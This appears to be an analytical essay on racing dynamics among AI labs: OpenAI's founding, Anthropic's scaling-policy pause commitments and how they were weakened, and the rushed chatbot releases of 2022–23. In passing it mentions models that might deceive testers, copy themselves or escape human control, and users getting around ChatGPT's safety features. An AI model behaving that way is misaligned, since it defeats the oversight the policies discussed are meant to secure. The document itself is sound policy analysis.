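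Musk's messages in early 2016 were more alarmed. On 19 February he wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In the worked example of Armstrong's model, however, overestimating a rival was the more dangerous mistake. Three days later, in a discussion about pay, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

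Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered the first message more calmly. He wrote that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, including how to make a system learn without labelled examples and transfer what it had learned to new problems. He also wrote that good people mattered more than huge computers, though he changed his mind about the computers within eighteen months.

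### Why the nonprofit needed investors

In December 2016, Musk began to doubt that OpenAI should be a nonprofit. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast, that OpenAI might not catch up, and that a nonprofit had less urgency.

OpenAI gives a different reason for the change. It says research in early 2017 led its staff to realise that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of compute. In July, Sutskever argued that a small lab could no longer keep up through cleverness alone, because researchers could now link hundreds of chips to run a single large experiment. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used for training AI, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough to build AGI.

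OpenAI's need for compute is hard to separate from its fear of Google, but Sutskever's estimates help distinguish them. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, had about 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 170 times as many as OpenAI. He also expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year. On that very optimistic forecast, 600 new chips would have matched Google Brain's 2017 computing power in a little over two years. A lab that didn't mind coming second could have waited for the price of computing power to fall. But Sutskever wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year and to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The research may have required a lot of money anyway, but OpenAI needed it urgently because it wanted to stay ahead of its rivals.

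Fear of China played a smaller part, reinforcing a shift toward a for-profit structure that the founders had already begun. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's AI ambitions, and wrote that "they" would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit in 2018 and then, at some unknown date, to a government project. But Musk had told Brockman a week earlier that the nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and Sutskever's update on 20 July had listed "designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks.

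### The fight over control

Under a draft division of shares from September 2017, Musk would have held 51.2% of OpenAI if it became a company, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Musk wanted what he called unequivocal initial control, but said it would fade quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. He wrote that he should probably lose if everyone else on such a board opposed him.

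After considering this, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on 20 September with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want such control, but they had seen during the negotiations how much control mattered to him, and he might choose to keep it once AGI was near. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

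In their email, Brockman and Sutskever applied OpenAI's founding argument to Musk, who had helped make it. If good intentions were not enough to make Hassabis trustworthy, they were not enough for Musk or anyone else who ended up in charge. They put a version of the same point to Altman, saying that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him and asking whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

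Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He had already let his money manager hold back a regular $5 million donation in August. The founders went back to the nonprofit for the moment, but this left them without a way to raise the money they thought they needed.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose sales could pay for research, and Musk called this the only plan with even a small chance of success. Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI itself. Musk left the board in February. That December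 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at 0%, "not 1%", unless it changed dramatically and found billions of dollars a year.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had created OpenAI LP, a company whose investors could earn a limited return, with anything above the limit going to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept control, and only board members with no stake in the company could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. In a draft of the announcement, OpenAI said that it had not been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit and feared that forming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission.

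Much of OpenAI's money came from Microsoft, a technology giant of the kind the founders had wanted to counterbalance. In 2016, Musk had said that he felt nauseous at a proposal for OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products in return for cheap computing. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's $13.8 billion investment gave it 27% of the company after OpenAI's later restructuring. The nonprofit received about 26%. Fortune also counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine years of tax filings, and the last change removed all references to safety. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal, and the company still describes safe AGI as part of its plan.

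Musk has not avoided the same pressures. He acknowledged in court that his own AI company, xAI, is a for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, between Musk's departure and the creation of the for-profit arm, OpenAI published a Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

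Brockman had made the same point to Musk in January, writing that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race "down to the wire". In Armstrong's model, the clause is a promise to have no enmity towards a careful rival, which would remove the reason to cut corners.

The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI would need to answer several questions before acting on this condition.

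- Is the other project close? Somebody has to estimate its chance of success, and AI companies hide their newest work.
- What counts as success? The draft Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. People could argue for years about whether a system met that standard.
- Is the project value-aligned and safety-conscious? The clause names no outside judge, so OpenAI can decide that a rival does not qualify.
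- Is the project ahead of OpenAI? The promise covers a project that comes close "before we do". If both are equally close, each may expect to finish first, and neither would step aside.

The clause is therefore weakest in a close race between labs that distrust each other, which is the kind of race most likely to make them cut corners. It would also have been hard to apply to DeepMind, because OpenAI's founders had started the lab out of distrust of DeepMind's leaders and owner with AGI, and they would have had to change their minds before helping it win. Still, the promise gave employees and critics a public standard to hold the company to. OpenAI repeated in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received nothing.

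OpenAI's commitment to step aside for another project survived the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain. The group lists nonprofit governance of AGI, once it is built, among the protections that were lost. In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as opposing the concentration of AI power in a few companies. index.vn points out that the principles do not mention the commitment. The omission doesn't cancel it, but employees and rivals now have less reason to expect OpenAI to keep it.

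### Was DeepMind what they feared?

Part of the fear was accurate. DeepMind was trying to build AGI, and Hassabis had said so publicly five years before OpenAI existed. Musk's phrase about one mind ruling the world was a hostile description of Hassabis's actual belief that a single project would be safest. Google also had far more money. Karpathy estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at about $250 million, excluding compute. That was nearly twice what OpenAI raised in all its years as a nonprofit.

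The claim that AGI was close had much weaker support. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind's best-known systems played board games and video games and generated speech. These results were remarkable, but they did not solve the problems that Sutskever had listed. Musk based his estimate of a more than 10% chance of AGI within two or three years mainly on DeepMind's talent and resources, and Sutskever, his own chief scientist, had told him that ideas were missing. AGI's failure to arrive does not refute the estimate, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. Sutskever was not pessimistic about progress, though, and by July 2017 he thought AGI might be possible within six to eight years.

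The founders also tended to treat Google as a single rival with one purpose, although their own information suggested otherwise. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, and that Google Brain's experiments had apparently used up DeepMind's share of the machines. Mallaby describes tension at about the same time between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who seemed short-sighted about AI's potential. OpenAI itself was using Google's computers, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move to Microsoft's.

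Google's greater resources did not give it a lasting lead in results. In early 2018, Brockman named two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI. He was defending his own record, so he may have been generous. But about a year later, DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve just from making models larger, and it temporarily fell behind OpenAI. Musk's 0% estimate was wrong, although he had made an exception for a dramatic change in resources, and OpenAI did then raise billions.

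### A counterweight or another competitor

Hassabis saw OpenAI's founding as a betrayal. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In Mallaby's account, they then used what they had heard to double-cross Hassabis. To people who believed in a single careful project, OpenAI took staff and also ended the hope that the best researchers would work together and could slow down without losing to anyone.

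OpenAI's founders argued that competition could make AI safer. Brockman told a journalist in 2016 that if many AI systems had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. A single powerful project would have nobody to stop it if its leaders turned out to be wrong or dishonest, and DeepMind's secret ethics board was a poor substitute for a competitor. This argument is serious, and the 2017 struggle over Musk's shares strengthens it by showing how quickly a project to benefit humanity could become a dispute about who would own it.

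But OpenAI's plan for spreading power was less firm than its early promise to share research widely suggested. In January 2016, after an acquaintance warned Musk that openness could be dangerous, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as AGI came nearer, and that openness was useful in the meantime for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Openness also helped DeepMind, the leader in the field, which used one of OpenAI's published algorithms in its 2017 work on simulated movement. Karpathy warned the next year that a lab unable to compete with Google might be helping it "for free".

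OpenAI did prevent Google from dominating AI alone, but its founding also led to more competitors. Some of its senior staff left to start Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. Power over AI is now less concentrated than it might have been under Google alone, though a handful of companies still hold it. Each of them has more rivals than DeepMind had in 2014, and in most versions of Armstrong's model, more rivals make a disaster more likely. This result depends on the assumption that every team would be equally careful if it had no rivals, and OpenAI's founders doubted that this was true of Google.

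Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced and reads much of the book's evidence as showing that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China. The best evidence for Mallaby's view is Facebook, which had tried to buy DeepMind and, by Sutskever's estimate, had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs in 2017, many times more than OpenAI. Google would therefore have faced a rich competitor in AI research anyway. But Zuckerberg did not share Hassabis's view of how important AI was, and in 2016 he dismissed Musk's fears about it as "hysterical". Without OpenAI, DeepMind might have had no serious competitor in building AGI for several more years.

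## Anthropic: a lab founded to compete and to restrain competition

A group of employees left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They knew they were adding another competitor to the race, but they argued that a careful company near the front could make the others more careful too. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It gave up the firm version of that promise in February 2026, partly because of what it expected its rivals to do.

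### Why the founders left OpenAI

In 2015, Greg Brockman tried to recruit Dario Amodei for OpenAI's founding team but failed. Amodei became a researcher at Google, then joined OpenAI in 2016. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, the tension between the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic began that year in a San Francisco group house. Amodei lived there with his sister Daniela, and Brockman, a friend of hers, often visited.

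The Decoder describes the later quarrels, drawing on reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. One was about whether OpenAI might someday sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei, unlike Brockman, found the idea completely unacceptable. Another was about control of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei, a leading figure in that work, apparently tried to minimize Brockman's influence over it. He also felt sidelined, for example when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. By the end of 2020, the Amodeis and several colleagues had left OpenAI.

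Amodei attributes his departure from OpenAI to a lack of trust. In a 2026 interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he said he saw no point in arguing with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He believed that making models larger greatly improved them, as NDTV notes, so he did not leave over a disagreement with OpenAI about how quickly AI would improve.

These accounts are weaker evidence than the emails from OpenAI's founding, because they come from people recalling a feud years later while their companies compete for customers. They suggest that principle and personal grievance both played a part. Still, Anthropic's founders had worked for years with the people they distrusted, while most of OpenAI's founders had judged DeepMind from outside.

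### The argument for building another lab

Amodei set out his reasoning in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had entered the field in 2014, hoping that AI would speed up medical research, but soon concluded that it would also bring serious dangers, and he wondered whether he should work on it at all. With a point about research that Anthropic made in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the argument for founding the company has four steps:

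1. Many groups can build powerful AI, so one group's refusal will not prevent it.
2. The danger depends on how developers train, test and guard their models. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster.
3. Safety research needs powerful models. Some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving testers, may appear only in models capable of it, so researchers who lack such models cannot study it properly.
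4. A careful company at the front can change what other companies do.

The first step repeats Altman's argument to Musk in 2015 and has the same weakness, since a new lab may make powerful AI arrive sooner. The second step is easier to accept, but it is at least as good an argument for regulation as for founding a company.

The third step depends on how much access outsiders can get. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, so some researchers can study frontier models without building their own. But a company has to grant that access, and outsiders may be unable to change how it trains its models.

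The fourth step is the most important. Without it, Anthropic would compete carefully, but its work would speed up the field without making other labs more careful.

Amodei also argues against stopping AI development on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is the arms-race narrative between countries. His argument for founding Anthropic was a separate one, about how the companies building AI would behave.

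### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Sutskever voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 and left the company in May 2024. A month later, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so the company was still racing to build superintelligence. A company that sells no products has less influence over its rivals, since customers cannot compare its safety practices with theirs.

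Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but he thought a pause was unrealistic, so he would build it himself. xAI's stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk distrusted OpenAI and Google, and he argued that a maximally curious AI would protect people because a universe with humanity is more interesting than one without. But curiosity is a poor safeguard, since scientists are curious about mice and still experiment on them. Anthropic's founders wanted to improve their rivals' conduct, while Musk mostly relied on giving his own AI the right character.

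### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push its competitors to match them. He stresses that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Suppose Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, and a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other companies that this was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media can have a similar effect.

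Hiring pressure can lead a rival to copy a safety practice only if recruits know and care about the practice, and the rival would lose more by missing out on those recruits than by copying it. Publishing a safety policy is easy and visible, so a rival might well do it to attract staff. A six-month pause in training is also visible, but the rival could lose its place among the leading companies, and few employers would risk that for a better chance with some recruits. Hiring pressure should therefore spread easy precautions more readily than those that would slow a race.

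Amodei names none of the practices that spread this way, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his strategy works. The mechanism is plausible, but his account is not independent evidence of its strength.

### What other companies copied

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, published policies in which a company lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions it will take if its models acquire them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also followed Anthropic in introducing filters that block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the EU later began requiring frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

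Anthropic was early, but that does not prove the others copied it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic credited the approach to Paul Christiano, ARC Evals (now METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models), and government proposals. The same people and governments could have influenced OpenAI and Google directly. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies also promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, which gave later adopters another reason. Anthropic probably made frameworks spread faster, though similar ones might have appeared without it.

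Anthropic has also acknowledged a failure of the policy. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those results did not show that the risk was high, however. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. Other companies copied the idea of a threshold, but they did not agree on when a model had crossed one.

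### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics object that a new frontier lab gives every other lab one more competitor to outrun. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports the strategy overall. He adds that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Its decision to hold back the first version of Claude is the best-known case.

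*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some of them argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build more capable successors. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on the practice. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

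The answer to this dispute depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. They were already helping to build some of the most powerful language models at OpenAI, so their departure partly moved existing talent from one company to another. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have advanced faster. But the split also gave OpenAI a close rival and investors a second company to fund. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs.

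Anthropic may therefore have both sped up the industry and raised its standards. Nobody has measured the two effects on a common scale, so Amodei's claim that the benefits have been larger is a judgement.

### The 2023 promise to pause

In the first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out to prevent catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by an AI model. It sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

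Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. "Scaling" meant making models more capable, through more compute or better methods.

To detect danger in time, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, which counts better methods as well as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model became dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the threshold would be 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but the next test, at 396, would trigger the warning early enough to stop before 600.

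If a test gave a warning and the next level's protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy gave Anthropic little room to excuse its own risks by pointing to rivals. Anthropic wrote that the danger of other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. It said this rule was meant to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because the others might.

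The exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help prevent the catastrophe, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions. It would first consult governments and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. An ordinary commercial competitor would have been very unlikely to qualify as such an emergency.

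### How the promise changed

Anthropic had already weakened this rule before the 2026 rewrite. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, the company would still pause training if a model needed stronger security than it had in place. But under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent precautions and so created a serious risk for the world, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

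The larger change came on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He saw little sense in making commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In its own explanation, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- The tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case for action.
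- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The last reason would apply even without rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause for years while it waited for protections that nobody knew how to build. Competition made such a long pause much more damaging.

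Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore loosened its commitment because of what rivals might do in future.

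Most of the remaining commitments to delay depend on the state of the race. They apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

| State of the race | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
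| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those rivals' overall precautions, and delay if necessary |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the commitments do not cover. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. If it decides to proceed mainly because its rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with those rivals. These rules make it harder to use competition as a casual excuse for proceeding, but they do not require a pause.

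There is a good argument for making some commitments conditional. In the two-country example from the first section, suppose racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing together is worth 2. If Anthropic promises to hold back whatever happens, its rival does best by racing, which gets it 5. If Anthropic will hold back only when its rival does, the rival has to choose between 4 and 2, so it has a reason to hold back. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

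### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's version of this idea is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which it updated in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

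- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The third condition sets a limit, but that limit depends on the least careful company. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective, so the first condition has to provide most of the restraint.

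Whether lower safeguards increase the overall risk depends on the kind of danger. If a rival's model already helps anyone who asks to make a biological weapon, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would prevent fewer attacks, because attackers could use the rival's model. The argument fails for the danger that an AI escapes human control, because a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own model safer. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

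*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been revising the framework. On 1 September 2026, however, the company was still applying the framework and linking to its April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. In this case, one of Anthropic's main rivals was adding precautions as its model became more dangerous.

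The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a broader condition. The company wrote that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, so the condition could apply even if no rival had released a dangerous system. It revised the framework that September. In early 2026, according to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

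By May 2025, all three companies had made some of their precautions depend on what other developers did. Anthropic hoped that safety frameworks would encourage companies to adopt each other's precautions, but the frameworks also let companies justify lowering their own when competitors were less careful.

### Should one company pause alone?

Defenders of the 2026 revision argue that a careful company that pauses alone hands the lead to a less careful one. An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose a company that keeps going will finish first, with a 20% chance of disaster. If it pauses, it can reduce its own risk to 5%, but a rival with a 30% risk may overtake it. If *q* is the probability that the company still finishes first after pausing, the overall chance of disaster is

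5*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 − 25*q* per cent.

This is below 20% only if *q* is more than 0.4. If the company is likely to lose its lead, pausing makes a disaster more likely.

However, the result depends heavily on how careless the rival is. If the rival's risk is also 20%, a pause reduces the danger whenever the company has any chance of staying ahead. A company that exaggerates its rival's carelessness will therefore refuse pauses that would have made everyone safer, and it has a financial reason to exaggerate because it earns more by continuing. The example also leaves out the possibility that the rival will slow down in response, as rivals partly do in Gan's model. That would make a lone pause more useful.

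Critics reply that a promise that lapses under competition fails when people need it most. Like the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a careful rival, Anthropic's commitment to delay is now weakest in a close race. Mowshowitz discusses how far the company broke its word in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and writes in a second article that many people had relied on Anthropic's promises when making important decisions.

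The loss of trust could also weaken the race to the top. If recruits expect Anthropic to drop a safety practice once competition intensifies, they have less reason to choose Anthropic over other employers, and those employers have less reason to copy the practice.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments and argued for the revision, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments in the first place. A board member similarly described the old approach as tying the company "to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The defenders have a point, since Anthropic wrote the policy before anyone knew what the highest safety levels would require, and a rigid rule can turn out to be wrong. But Odysseus wanted to be tied up because he expected his judgement to fail when he heard the Sirens, and a company in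 a close race has a similar reason to distrust its own.

Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down without having firmly promised to. In November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Investors did not punish the company for the short delay, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. But Anthropic chose the timing and length of this pause, and it has not yet had to decide whether to hold back when doing so would let a less careful rival overtake it.

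## Release decisions under pressure, from ChatGPT to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, partly because some of its executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. Google and Anthropic already had chatbots but were holding them back. Within four months, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had all launched theirs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude and keeps it for research |
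| August 2022 | Google offers limited public demonstrations of its chatbot, LaMDA |
| Mid-November 2022 | OpenAI's executives tell staff to release a chatbot in two weeks |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's managers declare a "code red" |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces a chatbot for its Bing search engine |
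| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic launches Claude |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public |

### Why Google and Anthropic waited

About a week after ChatGPT appeared, Google staff asked their managers whether the company was losing its competitive edge. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had more to lose than a startup. If its LaMDA model spread hateful misinformation, people might also stop trusting Google's search results. Dean said Google wanted to put such models into real products, but it was "super important we get this right".

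Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because, as Android Authority pointed out, a chatbot could reduce its advertising revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that search earns Google 100 when nobody has launched a chatbot. Google earns 90 if only it launches one, because people see fewer adverts, 70 if only a rival does, and 80 if both do. Google then does best by waiting until a rival launches and following at once. It would behave this way even if it didn't care about safety, so its caution before ChatGPT is weak evidence that it put safety first.

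In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave a different reason for holding Claude back. It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it was careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. It used Claude for safety research and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic published this explanation in March, after ChatGPT's success had made its restraint look good.

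*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, described Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. The paper argued that Anthropic's claim to care about safety was more believable because the company had given up something it could not get back.

### Why OpenAI did not wait

*ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reproduces in full the best early account of OpenAI's motives for releasing ChatGPT, a New York Times column by Kevin Roose. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. But in mid-November its executives told surprised staff to release an older chatbot in two weeks. Some executives worried that a rival would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought that people's reactions to the older model would help them improve the new one.

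Roose relied on anonymous insiders, and OpenAI declined to comment. But he published the column only two months after the launch, when memories were fresh. In November 2023, The Atlantic added that people at OpenAI had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic. Some observers guess that someone at OpenAI saw a demonstration of Claude, but they offer no direct evidence.

OpenAI was right that its rivals had chatbots, but it seems to have been wrong about what they would do. Google and Anthropic, the two companies best placed to upstage it, had both chosen to wait, although neither had promised to wait for long. Google was still telling its staff in December 2022 that it would not rush, and Anthropic had decided to keep Claude for research. Meta had released two language models earlier that year, but one flopped and the company withdrew the other after three days.

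If the rumours were about Claude, Anthropic's restraint did not reassure the company it most needed to. Competitors could hear about the model without knowing that Anthropic had decided not to release it. Announcing that decision in 2022 might have helped, but it would also have revealed how good Claude was.

The rush to release ChatGPT probably did little harm to the testing of its underlying model, an improved version of one OpenAI had released in 2020, though users did find ways around its safety features. The larger effect was on other companies. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, and more than 30 million within about two months.

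### Google's code red and Microsoft's Bing

Grant and Metz reported in December 2022 that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". The following April, Insurance Journal published *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation of what happened next, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees.

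The employees said the code red had changed how much risk Google would accept. Its leaders thought the public would forgive faults in products labelled "experiments". In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch.

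Before Bard's release, one employee who tried it called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its instructions for landing a plane would often cause a crash. In March 2023 members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard was not ready because it could do harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

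Google announced Bard (Bove, 2023) and opened it to the public about six weeks later. Fortune (2023) reported that its early testers included about 80,000 people at Google, but Google's leaders released it despite what some of the testers had found. As it opened, Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong".

Google is the clearest case of racing dynamics in the period, because the same managers, with much the same technology, accepted more risk after a rival's launch than before it. However, some of Google's problems predated the race. It had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in 2020 and early 2021. Many ethics reviews were voluntary, and some staff had found managers unwilling to let them work on fairness.

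Some employees thought that Google's checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, thought the code red had brought positive changes. Before it, engineers had struggled even to get access to Google's best models. Competition pushed Google, a cautious company, to release something useful as well as something unready.

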